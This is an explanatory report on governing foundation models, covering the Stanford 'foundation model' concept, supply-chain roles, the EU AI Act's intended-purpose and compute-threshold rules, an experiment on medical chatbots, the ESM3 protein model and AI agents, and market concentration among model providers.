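# Governing foundation models: concentrated power, control of access and shared responsibility in the AI supply chain

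## What foundation models are and who handles them

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its maker trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many different tasks. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but there are also foundation models for images, speech, computer code and proteins. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, and lawmakers have since adopted it. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most powerful models, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Union's AI Act calls roughly the same thing a "general-purpose AI model". As reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the Act's definition requires the model to be capable of competently performing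 a wide range of distinct tasks, while the Stanford definition requires only that somebody could adapt it to them.

### Pretraining and adaptation

Making a foundation model begins with pretraining. For a language model, developers take an enormous body of text, hide a word (usually the next one) and have the model predict it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the right word slightly more likely. This is called self-supervised learning, and because the hidden word is itself the correct answer, developers don't have to label the text by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of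 dollars. Before release, the developer usually trains the model further, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

Adaptation means fitting this general model to a particular job. A developer can train it further on examples of the job (fine-tuning), write instructions for it (prompting), or build other software around it, and most products combine these methods. Developers have adapted OpenAI's GPT models in rather different ways to make a hiring tool, a medical assistant and a coding agent.

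The hiring tool belongs to Indeed, a job site that invites people to apply for vacancies. Indeed's own software matches people to jobs, and a GPT model explains why a job suits the person. According to OpenAI's promotional account, Indeed started in 2023 with prompts that contained a few worked examples. This worked, but Indeed had to pay to process the same examples with every message. The two companies then fine-tuned a smaller GPT model, using the larger GPT-4 to produce some of the training material. The smaller model did about as well with 60% less text.

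For medicine, OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, which adds to the model a search of medical studies, links to a hospital's own policies, and controls on which staff can see what. OpenAI also sells the model alone to other firms that make medical software. One of them, Abridge, trains models on its own data for some features and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for others. OpenAI adapted the coding agent's model itself. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5.2 that the company optimised for long software tasks. ChatGPT for Healthcare also ran on GPT-5.2 at its launch, so in early 2026 models with the same pretraining were writing discharge summaries for hospitals and fixing bugs for programmers. Indeed's tool is based on older models in the same family.

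### The Stanford report

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report that Stanford posted in August 2021 and revised in July 2022. The report grew out of an informal group of students and faculty that began meeting in March 2021 and later became Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Computer scientist Percy Liang conceived the report and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani. Its more than 100 contributors included lawyers, economists, ethicists and physicians as well as AI researchers. Different groups wrote its 26 sections, and not every author holds every view in it.

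In Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and Liang explain why they wanted a new name. "Language model" left out images and proteins, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. After several weeks of debate and a tournament among candidates that included "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", they settled on "foundation" because a foundation comes first and is useless until somebody builds on it. The name drew a good deal of comment, and they had to explain that they were not calling these models the foundations of AI, or even good foundations, since a foundation can be shaky. They also acknowledged that a new name might obscure earlier criticism of large language models, though they thought it made that criticism more important because so much now depended on the models.

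The report centres on two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, could take on a new task from a description in its prompt. Nobody had specifically trained it to do that or expected that it would. Homogenization means that many applications come to depend on the same methods and eventually on the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues trace this over three decades. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share the design of a neural network, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. By 2021, nearly all of the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as Google's BERT.

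The two ideas are more worrying together. If a model's maker doesn't know all of its abilities and flaws, and thousands of products inherit them, then those products already contain flaws that nobody has found.

### Five stages, and what each actor can know

Bommasani and colleagues describe a sequence of five stages, with the model in the middle. People are the source of the data at the start and experience the benefits and harms at the end. One large company may run the whole sequence, or a different organisation may run each stage.

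The first stage is data creation, and almost anyone may have taken part in it by posting a photograph, describing a symptom on a forum or publishing a piece of code. These people know why they made the material, but they seldom know whether a company has trained a model on it because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers disclose little about their training data and do so unevenly. The next stage is data curation, in which the company that will train the model selects and filters the material, often with the help of hired data workers or specialist suppliers. Even the least selective scrape of the internet involves choices, and the curators know which ones they made. But the collection is too big for anyone to read, so they know its contents mostly through samples and automatic filters.

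The model provider is the organisation that trains the model and makes it available. Nobody knows more about the model's design, test results and known failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, identifies a difficulty: those who build a model understand its limitations but do not know what others will do with it. The provider may also be unaware of some of the model's emergent abilities.

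In the adaptation stage, knowledge is split almost evenly between the provider and the downstream firm. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a process in which the provider contributes the model and computing power, and the downstream firm contributes specialist data and expertise. The job site Indeed wrote the guidelines for its job messages and had people label the model's output, which OpenAI could hardly have done alone. But Indeed could not look through the text on which OpenAI had pretrained the model. A careful firm makes up for this by testing. Abridge, for example, evaluates each new foundation model itself, with clinical staff involved, before using it in a product. During adaptation, a firm can also make a flawed model tolerable by adding filters or rules that restrict its output.

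Deployment puts the finished system in front of people and is the first stage that affects them directly. A hospital knows its patients, its staff and how busy its wards are at night, but it may not know about a weakness that the model provider found a year earlier. Bommasani and colleagues mention, as one remedy, starting with a small share of users and expanding from there. The job site Indeed did something similar, going from one million messages a day to 20 million. Bommasani and colleagues cover what happens after deployment only in a footnote, which mentions monitoring and feedback to the earlier stages. In the 2026 safety report, monitoring is a separate stage, and so is the further training that providers do before release.

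Each participant in the supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and company knowledge, and customers personalise it by using it.

### Chips, cloud and capital

The five stages begin with data, so they leave out what a company must pay for before it can train on any. Bommasani and colleagues discuss hardware and the resources of big technology companies, but not as part of the sequence. A later project, in which Bommasani and Liang also took part, covers these earlier inputs. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract from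 them the dealings among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. They define one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation that receives the inputs is downstream.

The makers of chips and chip-making equipment, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, are far upstream in the supply chain. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sit between them and the model providers, and rent out the computing power for training and running models. Capital comes from venture funds and from companies such as Amazon, which agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, a model provider. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) add a layer of intermediaries that label data, fine-tune models or monitor them for others, but never deal with the public.

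The full AI supply chain looks more like a network than a chain. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI. Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI's models run on, was in talks in early 2026 to invest in OpenAI, though press reports of the sum ranged from $20 billion to $100 billion. A chip maker's investment in a model provider can thus return to it as payment for chips. Cen and colleagues' map of these links is densest around well-known companies because they started their searches from 36 model providers, searched in English, and did not capture private deals. When they checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were right on every point, four had sources they could not check, and one listed an established deal as proposed.

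### Judging the model and judging the product

Bommasani and colleagues thought it necessary to assess foundation models on their own, even though the effects on people depend on everything from the data to the setting where a model is used. They gave this advice the heading "Think ecosystem, act model". Many researchers and engineers work only on training, and they need some way to reason about the consequences of that work.

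A deployed system is much easier to judge than the model underneath it. Indeed's messages go to job seekers and have one purpose, so an assessor can count how often they steer women away from certain jobs. The underlying model has no definite outcome to count, because it might be used to write job messages, discharge notes or code, possibly at a company its maker has never heard of. The Stanford researchers asked providers instead to test the model on a set of tasks that represents its likely uses and to publish the results, much as makers of metals and plastics publish data sheets for engineers who will use the material in many different products.

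The comparison makes model testing look slightly more reliable than it is. An engineer knows which properties of steel matter to a bridge, and the data sheet lists them. For models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a system performs in real settings. The closest medical equivalent to a data sheet is HealthBench, a set of realistic medical exchanges that physicians helped OpenAI design and score. It is a serious attempt, but it covers only one field, and Abridge still tests new models again. Testing a model can therefore reduce uncertainty about uses that someone anticipated, but it cannot replace examining the product.

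### Who holds which role

Four roles recur along the supply chain. The model provider trains the foundation model and offers it to others. A downstream developer builds a product on a model that someone else trained. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work, and the user is the person who operates it. The AI Act uses "deployer" in this sense, but Reed and colleagues use it for the intermediate firm that adapts the model. They also use "recipient" for someone, such as a patient, who experiences the effects but had no part in producing them.

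| | Hiring tool | Medical assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who builds the product | Indeed | Abridge, or OpenAI itself | OpenAI |
| Deployer | Indeed | A hospital | A software company |
| User | The job seeker who reads the message | A clinician | A programmer |

The roles describe what an organisation does in a particular case, and one firm can hold several. The job site Indeed both builds its tool and runs it. OpenAI sells its model to Abridge but also partly competes with it, by selling hospitals a finished assistant that does some of the same paperwork. Firms also have views about which role should make decisions that affect people's livelihoods. In an interview that OpenAI published, Indeed insisted that employers "remain the final decision-makers in hiring", however much of the searching and evaluating AI takes over.

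This arrangement creates three governance problems. First, safety rules usually start from a product's intended use, which the maker of a foundation model mostly leaves for others to choose. Second, power is concentrated, because few organisations can afford to build the strongest models, and those few largely decide who may use them, on what terms, and how much outsiders may see. Third, when a product harms someone, the cause may lie with any of several firms or in how their parts fit together, and it is often unclear which of them was responsible for preventing the harm and which should pay for it.

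## Why rules based on intended use fit these models badly

Product safety law often depends on what the manufacturer says a product is for, which lawyers call its intended purpose. This works well for products that do one thing, such as medical devices.

Suppose a company makes software that warns nurses when a patient is about to get worse. The company declares this use on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. The declared use sets the product's risk class, based on how badly a failure could harm patients. The class determines how much evidence the company must produce and who checks it. The maker of a simple device can often check the evidence itself, while a riskier device needs outside approval. Because the use is narrow, it is clear what evidence would count. The company can run the software on the records of past patients and count the emergencies it missed. The Food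 and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has authorised AI products for this purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) explain in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that the FDA traditionally authorises a device for a specific use and medical condition.

The European Commission followed the same method when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes four risk classes, which depend on an application's intended use. The law leaves minimal-risk applications such as spam filters alone and bans those with unacceptable risks. A system intended for a listed high-risk use, such as hiring or education, has to meet requirements for things like data quality and human oversight. The 2021 list included the advertising of vacancies, so it would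 probably have covered messages to job seekers from the job site Indeed. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Commission relied on intended purpose because people at the time knew AI mostly from narrow uses. For those uses this was sensible, because regulators could ignore spam filters and concentrate on software that affects who gets a job.

### Where the procedure breaks down

The maker of a foundation model has no specific use to declare when it trains the model, because the purpose is decided later, often by someone else. It could say that the model is for general assistance, but nobody can derive a risk class from that description.

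The firm that puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use may not be the firm that trained it. In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) imagine a university admissions tool called AutoRa, which ranks applicants by asking a general-purpose model, SmartLLM, to compare them two at a time. University admission is a high-risk use, so AutoRa's maker must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But most of that data belongs to SmartLLM's provider, which may withhold trade secrets. AutoRa's maker knows the data it used to fine-tune the model, five years of the admissions board's decisions, but it can't easily tell what the model has retained from pretraining. In this case the risk class is right, but the law requires tests from a firm that lacks the material to carry them out.

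The purpose may also come from a user's prompt. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, several participants described asking language models which conditions might explain a patient's symptoms, or checking their own diagnosis against the model's. A doctor who does this with an ordinary chatbot turns it into a diagnostic aid with a single prompt, without its maker declaring that purpose. It is hard to say how common this is. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites American Medical Association figures that put the share of US physicians using AI in practice at 38% in 2023 and 81% in 2026, but these include scheduling and documentation tools.

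Finally, a provider can disclaim a purpose that it has good reason to expect. Hermanns and colleagues read the final AI Act as basing a general chatbot's risk class on the purposes its provider designates, whatever else the chatbot can do. The provider can accept the high-risk duties, leave high-risk uses out of its stated purposes but still help customers who want them, or forbid those uses in its terms and so avoid having to help. Hermanns and colleagues point out that a ban makes the product less attractive to buyers. That does little to deter a provider from imposing one if customers expect nobody to enforce it.

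American law gives less weight to the maker's stated purpose. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product separate from the assistant it sells to hospitals. People can upload their medical records and ask about test results, but OpenAI states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA can infer intended use from other evidence, including a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. They argue that if OpenAI hasn't built in safeguards against self-diagnosis, self-diagnosis is part of the intended use.

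Their account of the FDA's powers usefully corrects the idea that a disclaimer decides whether a chatbot is a medical device. But their argument from missing safeguards applies very broadly. Almost any general chatbot will discuss a persistent cough, so almost any would become a medical device, and the FDA would still have to decide which of a thousand conditions to test it on.

### An experiment on keeping a model to its purpose

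A developer might try to solve the problem by writing the permitted use into the model's instructions. Weissman and colleagues tested whether this works.

They relied on a distinction in US law. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it offers general information and lets the clinician check the basis for its recommendations. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software does count as a device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if clinicians use it in an emergency, when they have no time to check its recommendations.

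The researchers tested two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore avoid specific directives, especially in urgent cases. They first asked about preventive care for an imaginary patient, then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they sent a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They covered five medical specialties and ran each sequence five times, so each percentage for the emergencies and the plea is based on 25 answers. In a second version, they added 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions.

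| Share of answers that resembled a device's | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The 48 examples left the overall rates for emergencies unchanged. The plea was hardly needed, since GPT-4 had already broken the rules every time without it. The zeros for preventive care do not count four answers in which Llama-3, given only the rules, began to give specific directives before replacing them with a refusal.

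All of the advice was clinically appropriate. The models told people to call an ambulance, give naloxone for an overdose or, in some cases, start intravenous antibiotics, which only a trained clinician should do. The experiment therefore shows that a stated purpose did not keep the models from functioning as medical devices, not that they were dangerous. Both models are now old, and Weissman and colleagues tried only two ways of instructing them, so a newer model may well follow such rules better. That may not be desirable, because a model that kept to its label by refusing to suggest naloxone to a bystander could leave an overdose untreated.

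Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA might authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to particular conditions, or approve firms instead of individual devices. They concede that nobody yet knows how best to judge the safety of a tool with such broad uses. European device law has a similar problem. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines the EU rules that require a maker to define, estimate and reduce a device's risks, and finds that they conflict with a model's general capabilities even after a firm has fine-tuned it for one medical task.

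### How the AI Act gained a second category

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The surprising arrival of large language models in late 2022 only partly explains why such rules were added later, though Hermanns and colleagues attribute the change to it. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its own amendments on general-purpose systems on 6 December 2022, only a week after ChatGPT's release. Its text would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might put to high-risk uses. It exempted providers whose instructions explicitly excluded all such uses, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

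In early 2023, Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* that the law should focus on specific high-risk applications rather than the pretrained model. They still wanted some minimum standards for every large generative model and a duty on firms along the supply chain to cooperate. Helberger and Diakopoulos, in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, also from early 2023, doubted that rules based on intended purpose could work at all for systems used so widely and for purposes their users choose. They proposed a separate risk category for these systems, with duties to monitor for wider harm to society like those the EU already imposed on very large online platforms.

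The European Parliament moved towards the second view. According to *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, its June 2023 text was the only draft with detailed rules on foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the law to regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. The compromise reached in December 2023 kept binding rules for models but reserved the strictest for the most capable models. The resulting law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In these terms, GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT, which adds an interface and other software, is a system.

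The rules for models came late in the drafting but have taken effect sooner than those for high-risk systems. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission designed its original proposal around the duties for high-risk systems, but these will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

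### The definition and the two thresholds

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reproduces the Act's full definition. A general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks and be able to form part of many downstream systems, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

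Since "significant generality" has no precise meaning, the Commission published guidelines in 2025 with a numerical indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22. The law firm Freshfields mentions speech transcription and image enlargement as tasks too narrow to count, however much computation went into the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general enough.

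A simple rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean. For a language model of the usual design,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^23. It would just have qualified.

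The second threshold, 10^25, is a hundred times higher. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could seriously harm public health, safety or society as a whole. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, is above the threshold at 3.8 × 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or influence, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users.

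The lawmakers based the threshold on training computation because models have generally become more capable as developers have used more of it, and because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when the model has no customers, declared uses, test results or record of harm. But training computation measures effort, and a developer with a more efficient method can get the same abilities with less. The threshold also ignores the computation a finished model uses to produce an answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that a general sense of which models matter won't be enough to achieve the Act's goals, and asks how the Commission's AI Office, with limited resources, will cover everything the law might apply to.

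### Uses, models or both

Supporters of regulating only uses can point out that products harm people in particular settings, where a good model doesn't guarantee good results. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* summarises a trial with 1,298 members of the public that supports this argument. When the researchers gave three language models written medical scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant conditions in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified them in about a third of cases, no better than a control group that could use other resources, such as an internet search. A regulator that had examined only the models would have learned almost nothing about this failure. Rules for uses also spare a small developer from answering for uses that its customers will never make of its model.

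The best argument for regulating models by capability is that some people will lie about their purpose. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't buy a product labelled for it, so a list of high-risk uses won't catch them in time. It may also be cheaper to correct a flaw once, in the model, than to have thousands of downstream firms each find and correct it, often without access to the training data. California's SB 53 takes this approach, leaving uses to other laws and placing its duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

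The AI Act combines the two approaches, and the evidence on the whole favours this. GPT-4's answers in the emergency scenarios suggest that a general model's declared use is a poor predictor of what it will do, and the trial suggests that a capable model can still make a poor product. The drawback is having two sets of rules and many disputes about the boundary between them. Some economists argue on other grounds that regulating only downstream firms can make products less safe, an argument about responsibility along the supply chain. A combined law also has to sort models and systems into the right categories, and two cases from 2026 show how this can go wrong.

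### A protein model that may escape

ESM3 is a foundation model for proteins, made by EvolutionaryScale. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords about its function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to design new proteins for medicine. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, worry that somebody could also use it to design a pathogen. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge from the model's documentation, without running experiments, that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. Other researchers think today's biological models are unlikely to add much to the real danger, since an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

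The Act ought to cover ESM3 if the danger is real, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it does not meaningfully regulate the model at present. The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, mention biological weapons when they describe systemic risk, and the annex for designating models lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output to consider. But the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, and the texts conflict on whether ESM3 is. One recital suggests that a self-supervised model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general enough, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The Commission's guidelines, however, use language output as a criterion, because no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. They also exclude models trained specifically for physical systems. The guidelines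 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

They propose that the Commission read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, or drop the language requirement from its guidelines. Dropping the requirement may not work for the version that worries them most, the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download. The two larger versions are available only through EvolutionaryScale's interface, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues say the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, but EvolutionaryScale published that figure for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on one pass over 771 billion tokens takes only 6.5 × 10^21 operations. Without the language requirement, the largest version would meet the 10^23 indicator, but the smallest would still fall below it.

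Their more ambitious proposal is to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take years, but it would correct the lawmakers' mistake of using generality as a sign of danger, when a model can be dangerous within a single science. Stretching the word "general" to cover ESM3 could also bring in harmless models that do many different things with, say, weather data.

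### Agents, whose tasks come later

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a company's accounts, with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example from 2025, when Anthropic set up its model Claude to run a small office vending machine. Claude had to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

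Selling snacks is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and it led to nothing worse than a financial loss. But if an office manager asks the same agent to reorder drinks on Monday and rank job applicants on Tuesday, its use moves into a high-risk category even though nobody has changed the software. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that systems have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that agents have neither.

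Under the Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use its provider did not designate legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Hermanns and colleagues find it hard to imagine how the organisation could fulfil them all, particularly those about training data. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. This might be reasonable for a company that spends six months building a hiring tool on someone else's chatbot, but it makes much less sense when an office manager types one request with no idea that it has changed the company's legal position.

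Agents are still better covered than ESM3 in one respect. Most of them run on large language models, which easily fall within the general-purpose category, and the strongest of those models also exceed 10^25 operations. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice for model providers requires extensive precautions against misuse, which the Act itself addresses relatively little. A provider can test in advance whether its model will help an agent break into a computer, but not whether the agent will rank one company's applicants fairly, because nobody has given it that task yet.

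## How building the strongest models became concentrated in a few firms

In 2021 only a few organisations could train a model the size of GPT-3, and the Stanford researchers expected the number to stay small. OpenAI had made GPT-3 much better than its predecessor mainly by using more parameters and data and training it for longer, without any major new idea in its design. If making models bigger was the way to improve them, the best ones would come from those with the most computing power and data: well-funded start-ups, the big technology companies and governments. The researchers compared the market that might result to defence and chip manufacturing, where high entry costs keep out almost everyone.

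Concentration raised worries about who would make decisions as well as who would make money. If a government office builds its services on a company's model, some of the office's authority passes to that company, and people may find it harder to contest how the office treats them. A provider could also write its licences so that it receives data from every product built on its model, which would strengthen its lead.

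Concentration also matters for economic reasons. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), forecasts that AI will raise productivity assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. Such access depends largely on whether new companies can enter the market and whether customers can switch providers cheaply.

### Why large firms have lower costs

Most of the cost of a foundation model comes before the first sale. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, distinguish the high fixed cost of pretraining, a much lower cost of fine-tuning for each use, and a low cost of running the model whenever somebody uses it. Leaving fine-tuning aside,

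average cost = training cost ÷ units sold + running cost per unit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $300 million to train a model and $2 to run it for every million tokens it sells. If it sells 10 trillion tokens over the model's life, it must charge $32 per million to break even, including $30 to recover the cost of training. If it sells 100 trillion, it needs to charge only $5. A newcomer with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales would lose $27 per million tokens if it matched that price.

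Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most advanced models tended towards a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it at lower cost than several could. A single producer would be efficient in one sense, because nobody would pay to train similar models twice, but it could charge far more than its costs.

The number of firms that can survive depends on the size of the market. If customers want 300 trillion tokens at $5 per million, three equal firms can each recover a training cost of $300 million. If the next generation costs $900 million to train and demand stays the same, there is room for only one firm. If demand also triples, there is room for three again. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of their paper from a year earlier, leaves open whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

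Training costs have grown. The Stanford report gives an estimate of over $4.6 million for training GPT-3, plus $11.4 million to $27.6 million for research and development. Estimates for GPT-4 exceed $100 million. For Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, Korinek and Vipra cite $130 million for computing alone, 28 times the GPT-3 figure. They also cite long-run growth of about 3.1 times a year, which would bring the cost to nearly $4 billion by 2026. Developers rarely publish such numbers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost in the "hundreds of millions", which suggests slower growth. Even so, a leading model now costs at least 40 times as much as GPT-3 did, and the usual estimates leave out the trial runs before the final one.

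### Chips, people and feedback

Developers need scarce inputs as well as money, and chips are the clearest example. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, by one estimate from early 2024. Google trains its models on chips it designed, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing their own, but a start-up has to buy or rent what is available.

Experienced researchers are also scarce, and they prefer to work where chips are plentiful. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21% in 2004. A newcomer often has to hire researchers away from the market leaders by paying them more. Free data is becoming harder to get because many publishers now block the programs that collect text for training. Developers can use models to generate some of the training material instead, but that takes more computing power.

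A successful model also gives its developer a record of how people use it, which rivals lack. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT, so more users could mean a better model, and a better model could attract more users. This loop seems weaker than the one that helped make search engines and social networks so hard to challenge. A person gains little when a stranger joins ChatGPT, and Korinek and Vipra do not think conversations are the main source of improvement. If each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, more data may even help a firm that is behind more than it helps the leader.

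A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, and can do so before anyone outside the firm has access. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers. Whether this lets one firm pull far ahead depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Several developers have had strong coding models at the same time, which may be why none has done so yet.

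### Expansion into neighbouring markets

A firm that leads in one part of the supply chain can use its position to gain an advantage in another. Microsoft and Google both built language models into their office software, and in 2023 they set the same price for business users, $30 a month. Vipra and Korinek saw this as a possible sign of an emerging duopoly. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which let them start building products before their competitors. A model provider can also compete with its own customers, as OpenAI did when it began selling hospitals an assistant that overlaps with Abridge's.

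Customers sometimes gain from vertical integration. When one firm provides the model and another makes the product, the buyer pays both firms' profit margins, so a single firm that does both has a reason to charge less. But it also has a reason to offer its rivals worse terms or refuse to supply them. In 2025, for instance, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which had labelled training data for Meta's competitors Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

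Money sometimes travels in a circle between these companies. In one circle that Cen and colleagues trace, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in April 2024. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which put money into OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In shorter circles, a supplier invests directly in its customer. Nvidia invested in Elon Musk's xAI, whose Colossus supercomputer was running on 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, and Oracle invested in the Canadian developer Cohere, which rents Oracle's computers.

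These links don't prove that the invested money came back to the investors, and G42 had helped found MGX before Microsoft's investment. Financing a customer is a common way to sell expensive equipment, and it has helped smaller developers compete. But it makes demand hard to judge. If customers pay a supplier partly with money it invested in them, its sales could fall sharply once the investments stop. And when chips run short, a supplier that owns part of one customer may be tempted to supply the others last.

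### A count of the industry's dealings

Cen and colleagues' map, drawn from their 13,000 documents, is also the broadest attempt so far to measure concentration across the AI supply chain. For this analysis they kept only established ties between companies, such as supply, investment and partnership, which left 3,677 companies. They counted each tie once for every month in which it was reported, however many reports appeared that month. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in all 48 months.

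One of their measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists calculate by squaring each company's share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 1 and ten equal companies score 0.1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score.

| Kind of tie | Companies | Share of the top tenth | HHI | 1 ÷ HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 0.020 | 51 |
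| Investment | 2,020 | 73% | 0.012 | 83 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 79% | 0.025 | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 0.036 | 28 |

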